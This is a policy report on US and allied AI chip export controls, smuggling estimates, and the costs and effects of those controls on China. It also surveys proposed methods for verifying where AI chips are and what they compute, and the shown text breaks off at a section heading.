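In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners got nearly free access, countries under an American arms embargo got almost none, and the rest faced limits on quantity. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, although Germany and France, fellow members of the European Union, were in the top one. The rule also controlled the export of the weights of some closed models.

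Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The regulation remained law until a new rule formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

### The rule of November 2026

Under controls on shipments alone, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a data centre in another country. The new rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to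 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule can apply even when no chip moves. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator whose chips are already installed may need permission to rent them to a restricted customer. To enforce this, BIS relies on records held abroad. Suppliers are supposed to keep evidence of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

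The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of resale there. US-based companies are exempt if they report what they receive. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only pre-approved parties take part. Foreign factories and packaging firms need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if BIS does not recognise the designer, which immediately causes problems for designers based in Israel.

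Countries that tolerate evasion may face limits on their exports to the United States. But under the rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security judges applications for data centres case by case rather than imposing a ban. The administration has also allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than its Blackwell line, directly to Chinese customers.

### What Congress would ask of allies

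The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end the practice of waiting for allies. According to Tom's Hardware, its two main restrictions would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and cover every factory and affiliate of five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Its sponsors targeted whole companies because a firm could otherwise buy a machine for an older factory and move it to an advanced one.

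Under a proposed US bill, American agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories concerned. Supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 more days in some circumstances. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would apply American restrictions to foreign equipment. Late in 2026, negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies get US permission.

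The AI OVERWATCH Act would require less of allied governments. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip sales to China and a chance to block them by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The president could have vetoed such a resolution, which would have limited that power. A later version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Allies would not have to pass any laws, but some of their data centres would lose customers.

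By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put both bills into the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. The package still had to pass, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act. Its trade minister told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (quoted in Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, 2026). He said he would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and he raised the possibility of countermeasures. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it would mean losing nearly all of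 ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales of €44–45 billion.

Germany, France and three other EU members backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarizes a POLITICO report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that existing European controls worked and nothing was leaking. This does not fully answer the American complaint, which is largely about sales and repairs that European law permits. He also said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them, which is a stronger point because a government that has had no say in a control has less reason to enforce it.

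### Secure supply for members

A state may also join a chip coalition to secure its own supply, which is a different aim from denying chips to outsiders. A country that depends on chips made in Taiwan would suffer from an earthquake or a blockade there even if China could not buy any chips.

Stockpiles are the simplest protection, but they don't suit all goods equally. Photoresist expires within months, and stored AI chips lose value whenever a better generation appears. Shared investment gives longer-lasting protection. Governments can help pay for a second source in another country, as the United States and Japan have done with TSMC factories on their territory, though a new plant takes years. Members can also warn one another of shortages. Because chips ship well after they are fabricated, a stoppage in Taiwan might take around four months to affect buyers of finished chips. A prompt warning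 would let buyers use that time to ration supplies or look for alternatives, but companies would have to reveal stocks and orders that they normally keep secret.

The main attempt to organise this cooperation is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. Signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and "intend" to cooperate more closely, but they accept no quotas, deadlines or duty to share supplies in a crisis.

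On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another statement in San Francisco. The statement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and proposes five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation. Japan and South Korea signed it, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the two tightest chokepoints in the chip supply chain, did not.

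The group has achieved little so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but finds it unclear how either will be financed or monitored. A new chip factory costs billions, so the fund could pay for studies and smaller projects but not for a chip industry like Taiwan's. The group's first site would be a planned industrial zone in the Philippines. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that the Philippine government had not signed the zone's framework agreement by mid-November, and that opponents feared the zone would displace farmers and fishing communities.

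At the group's launch, the State Department described it as "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, predicts that the group will both protect members from Chinese pressure and curb China's technological expansion. The texts can be read either way. The San Francisco statement does not name China, but it commits its signatories to guarding sensitive technology against "hostile actors".

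Not all Pax Silica members want both. The European Commission signed the founding declaration for the EU in June 2026, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure supply and new business as reasons. Five months later, its trade commissioner objected to the MATCH Act. Membership also does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco statement on 15 November, and the next day BIS published the rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to both countries.

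## Have the chip controls worked, and what have they cost?

The controls have very probably kept a great deal of computing power out of China. But smugglers have moved far more chips than supporters of the controls expected, and Chinese models remain close behind American ones. The controls have also led to lost sales, Chinese retaliation and quarrels with allies.

The chip controls were meant to limit China's computing power, not to stop Chinese AI altogether. The test is therefore how much computing power Chinese developers have compared with what they would have had without the controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that he did not believe the controls were designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and he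 wanted to keep China from getting that many chips.

### How much computing power does China have?

Nobody can count China's chips directly, so researchers work from customs records, company sales and reports of individual data centres. Epoch AI has used all three methods. The most recent figures, in its *Geopolitics of AI*, come mainly from customs records. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by who bought them, and an older Epoch AI dataset covers known AI chip clusters.

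| What Epoch AI counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, including those China makes itself | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owns the chips | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Computing power of known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The figures for China differ partly because they measure different things. The ownership figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips would add about three percentage points, which brings the total close to the customs figure. The cluster figure depends on which data centres researchers could identify. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that uses Epoch AI's cluster data treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

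None of these counts fully covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rented chips to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its total as accurate only to within a factor of ten because of renting and smuggling. Still, the United States has at least five times as much AI computing power as China under all three of Epoch AI's methods.

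### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms cannot yet make in large quantities. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia is growing much faster.

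In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 are equivalent to at most 115,000 leading Nvidia chips.

TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips this year. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei is winning a market that Washington and Beijing have largely closed to Nvidia. The supply of chips in that market is small, so China can still fall further behind in total computing power despite these gains.

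Chinese chips are also harder to use. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, whereas the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

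The researchers estimated the total in two ways and blended the results:

- They added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that investigators catch about a quarter of smuggling. The result was about 530,000.
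- They multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips that each seemed to sell, and added some for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

Two cases make up most of the first count. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though in the indictment they specify only $510 million worth that reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

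The detection rate matters most and is largely a guess. The researchers based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is similar, but both studies use the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

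These numbers cast doubt on Amodei's argument that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 individual chips were smuggled over two years. At about $25,000 each, the price in several of the H100 cases, they would have cost well over $10 billion. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a national total of around two million H100-equivalents.

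China already has its "millions of chips" in a sense, but they are spread across many companies, and American developers have far more. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Anthropic's case for the controls

Six days before President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), urged the opposite in a statement to the Senate, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chhabra argued that China had plenty of energy and talent and lagged meaningfully only in computing power, so chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor that the United States could control.

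Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and calls the controls "incredibly successful". Its best evidence is that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland with no stake in the American debate, agrees that computing power is scarce in China.

Anthropic also answers the objection that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. It argues that finding more efficient ways to train a model takes many experiments, and experiments need chips. A company with more chips can therefore discover more improvements, and it gains more from each one.

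But Anthropic also says Chinese models are not far behind, which it attributes to smuggling, rented chips, talent and distillation. That explanation may well be right, but it makes the claim of success hard to test, because a wide gap would be taken as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. The hardware figures are better evidence because they don't depend on how good anyone's models are.

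### What did DeepSeek show?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. V3 came close to leading American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said it cost about $6 million to train. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or that advanced AI no longer needed many chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.

DeepSeek's $6 million figure covered one training run and excluded the researchers' earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. The company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion.

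Amodei also argued that V3's saving was normal. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, and American companies had developed their comparable models roughly a year earlier. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, so that one of its ability would have cost about half as much to train even then. Together, these estimates imply an eightfold saving. Eight times V3's $6 million is $48 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's".

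Both factors in this calculation are Amodei's guesses. In 2020 his team published a rate of 1.68-fold a year for improvements in algorithms alone. At that rate, the expected saving would be little more than threefold, and DeepSeek would look ahead of the trend. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then, and he credits V3 with real engineering innovations.

R1 showed less about efficiency, because DeepSeek had added a second stage of training that was so new that a small amount of computing power brought large gains. In this stage, a model learns to reason through problems by trial and error. Amodei expected several companies to be able to do this for a while, until the stage became expensive and those short of chips fell behind. By late 2026, Chinese developers had not fallen far behind.

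DeepSeek's early models showed that a Chinese company with tens of thousands of chips, many bought before the United States banned their sale to China, could follow the leading AI companies closely. Because DeepSeek had so many chips, its models are not evidence that chips had stopped mattering.

DeepSeek's 2026 models would be a better test of the controls if outsiders knew which chips it trained them on. In May 2026 Anthropic cited US government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim about DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies, naming Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the claims are true, the models are evidence of weak enforcement and of how much Chinese developers still want American hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports the second point,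 reporting that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of an earlier model.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. According to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, he said they had pushed Chinese companies to buy from domestic designers and Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

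Huang wanted the world's AI to run on American technology. Programmers who have spent years with Nvidia's CUDA software find it hard to switch, so keeping Chinese customers on Nvidia chips keeps them from Huawei. If developers have to use Huawei's chips instead, they report bugs and write missing tools, which helps fix the weak software that now puts buyers off.

The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal of American policy that Washington could cut off their supply at any time. China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024. TrendForce finds that the restrictions sped up China's efforts to build its own supply chain.

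Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Chhabra adds that China will never accept lasting dependence on American chips and would buy them only until its own were good enough. It would then compete abroad, as its companies did in mobile networks. By this argument, selling chips to China gives Huawei time to catch up.

### The H200 sales

The argument was partly tested when the United States relaxed its own ban. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. It was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*.

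The terms followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main ones:

- Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, or reduce the supply available to them.
- Buyers had to follow screening procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected its 25% as a tariff when they entered the country.

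At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei called the sales a big mistake and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none because the companies held back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through American territory. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

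In August China let in the first H200 chips for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In the quarter ending 25 October Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips, including the H200, to Chinese customers. Financial Express cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, so either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales.

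Then the American side changed course. Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Four days later the government issued its rule on remote access. On 17 November Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

Beijing's reluctance is evidence against the idea that China would stay dependent on American chips if the United States sold them. But it came after three years of controls, which could equally have caused the reluctance by making China distrust American supply.

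### What the controls have cost

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to measure. In April 2025, the United States stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The company expected to write off $4.5 billion of inventory and lose $10.5 billion of revenue in half a year as a result, according to Trend's *Šéf Nvidie balansuje v kľúčový okamih*. The H20 had few other buyers, but when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell its general models to someone else, so losing a Chinese sale of those costs it less. Investors still valued the company at nearly $6 trillion at one point in 2026.

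China has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in specialised chips and infrared optics. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules on lithography machines, China announced that exporters of both metals would need licences. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

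Rare earths, which go into powerful magnets for cars and weapons, gave China more leverage. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get rare-earth shipments moving again. In September 2025 Washington extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which China called "extremely egregious", according to The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. Both sides suspended these last two measures for a year after Trump and Xi met that October.

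The same dispute also affected European companies. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips for cars and appliances, none of which could run a frontier model. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, citing fears that technology and production would move to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips, and some cut production, before the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

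The AI chip controls were only part of the cause, since tariffs and a dispute over Nexperia's management also contributed. But the Nexperia case makes the allies' complaint about the MATCH Act easier to understand, because it showed that factories in Europe can stop when the conflict between the United States and China escalates.

### What would have happened without the controls?

Chhabra told the Senate that the important question was where the competition with China would stand without the controls. Any answer can only be a rough estimate. In 2023 Nvidia said that China usually brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If that share had held, Chinese companies might now have at least twice their present share of the world's computing power.

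That probably overstates the effect, because Chinese companies also have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could hardly have matched American spending. Since 2025, China's own import limits have also kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell. American controls therefore don't explain the whole gap, especially the part that opened in 2026.

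Somewhat stronger evidence suggests that controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than controls on finished chips. Smugglers can carry servers through Malaysia, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. Huawei's low chip output and lack of memory are what one would expect if the equipment controls were working. Smugglers evade the ban on chip sales much more often, though it still makes chips more expensive and harder to gather in one place.

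The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to isolate. A Chinese model may be good because its developers rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, distilled an American model or found a better training method, and companies have reasons not to disclose any of these.

It is also still unclear whether the controls will eventually create a stronger Chinese industry. They could hold China back for five years and still leave it with suppliers it would not otherwise have built. Mass production of high-bandwidth memory in Chinese factories would be an early sign. If that happens and Huawei's output in 2028 is well above 1% of Nvidia's, Huang's warning will look much more convincing.

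## How could states check where AI chips are and what they do?

Inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre if its owner lets them in, and a server can roughly check a chip's location over the internet. It is much harder to show what the chips compute without exposing the owner's secrets, and the tools for this are unfinished. Finding a hidden data centre is even harder if it is small.

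A coalition needs such checks because buyers in member countries can pass chips on to outsiders. Rivals need them because a state that limits its own AI development falls behind if the other side secretly continues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that export controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones, so American companies might be able to sell more chips abroad if someone could check how buyers used them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States speed up work on tools for these checks now, before anyone has agreed to slow AI development.

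Verification has to establish where the known chips are, what they compute, and whether anyone has hidden others. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips at the declared address still doesn't know whether they are being used to train a forbidden model, or whether the owner has hidden more at another site.

### Registers and inspections

A chip register would record each chip's serial number at the factory and every later change of owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such registers as feasible in the near term. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think an agreement could track every new advanced chip until it reaches a data centre, because so few factories make them. But an American register would miss Huawei's chips unless China let someone record them in Chinese factories. A register would also reveal how much computing power each owner has, which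 companies and armed forces may prefer to keep secret.

Paperwork alone is weak evidence because people can forge it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a spot check that no export agency uses yet. BIS, which runs the American chip controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

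Suppose an owner has secretly resold a tenth of its chips. If asked to produce one randomly chosen chip, it could do so 90% of the time, but it could meet 20 such requests only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. Twenty requests would therefore have about an 88% chance of exposing the resale, whether the owner had bought 2,000 chips or 200,000. Producing the chips would cause little disruption, since data centres already remove faulty ones.

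Inspectors can also visit in person to compare serial numbers with the register and test whether the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but costly, and invasive because inspectors see the building, its layout and its inventory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start visits immediately if the inspected state agreed. However, prosecutors in the Supermicro smuggling case say the accused used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Live video is cheaper than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it lower because it is easier to fake.

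In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting particular facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret nuclear-weapons programme there. After that failure, it began to judge each state on a much wider range of information. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A server at a known place sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Satellite positioning is less suitable. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* explains that satellite signals are too easy to fake and often cannot get through data centre walls.

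Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled there and back, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, which places the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. A signal that travelled partly by radio could have come from farther away, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can't be more than about 1,500 km away. The chip is usually much closer than either figure, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to answer.

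If the server is in Singapore, this is enough to rule out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

A fast reply from a chip can prove that it is near a server, but a slow reply can't prove that it is far away. The chip may be close by on a slow network, or its operator may have added the delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A fast reply to a server in Singapore can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow reply to a server in Shanghai cannot. It makes sense to ask owners to prove that a chip is near an approved place, and to inspect if they can't.

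The method reveals little about the owner. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it usually locates a chip only to within a country, and the chip can delay its reply so that the timing is just enough to confirm that it is in the permitted region. In tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, however, network timing gave more precise results, placing one chip within 270 km of its declared site and another within 44 km.

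Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks as highly effective, but a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to them. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because they consider evasion by a well-resourced state, which might extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better protection before states rely on these checks. Delay checks can therefore be good enough to catch smugglers but too weak for a treaty between great powers.

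The Chip Security Act, the US bill on tracking exported chips, would accept inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found that signals were the cheapest of the three.

The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

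On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

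Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will determine where chips are during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence also gathers data on how heavily the chips are used, how much power they draw and what faults they develop, according to Converge Digest, so a foreign cloud company that installs it shares much more with Nvidia than its chips' location.

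### What are the chips computing?

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore, for example, could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Functions built into the chip could supply some of that context. Some chips can already confirm that they are running approved software, or run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot see into. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two states could test a model in such an area without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues think built-in functions could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip does. But each state would have to trust chips from suppliers it may regard as hostile, and current designs may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

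Another approach is to attach a separate device that monitors what goes into and out of the chip. One proposal, FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring declared chips as proposed but not finalised.

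A data centre can also keep a log of its work to show that the chip time left unexplained is too little for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 7 million, 200,000 remain unexplained. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in training. At that rate, the unexplained hours could provide about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the 10²⁵-operation limit in some proposals.

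The log only helps if it is accurate, so a verifier would pick random entries, run the same work again and compare the results. If 5% of the entries were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Checking an operator's work by re-running it is difficult in practice. The same program can give slightly different results each time, and Baker and colleagues treat controlling that variation as an unsolved engineering problem. The verifier also needs the operator's code and data, which are among the operator's most valuable secrets. The two sides would therefore need a small data centre that neither could use to steal from the other, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

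Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method, which is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and only slow links to the outside could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to see the equipment and keep monitoring it, but would not need to see any code. The method would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

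### Finding chips that nobody has declared

National intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted communications and informants to look for another state's hidden chips without its consent. They may learn far more about that state than an agreement would allow. But Baker and colleagues note that such evidence is hard for outsiders to check. A government that accuses another of cheating may have to expose its sources to persuade its partners.

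Ownership records have large gaps. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks unusual. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single study and accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They cannot fully rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner tried to conceal it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

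How much this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of an H100's top speed, a hidden site would reach those limits in roughly these times:

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
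| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Very likely |

A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed the agreement's limit in less than a year if the limit were 10²⁵ operations, but would need years if it were 10²⁷.

Employees may know about sites that satellites miss. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. Such rewards could help enforce export controls, because the witnesses often live in countries where they can safely talk to American officials, but an engineer in a secret government data centre would take a much greater risk by reporting it.

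### How ready are the tools for a treaty?

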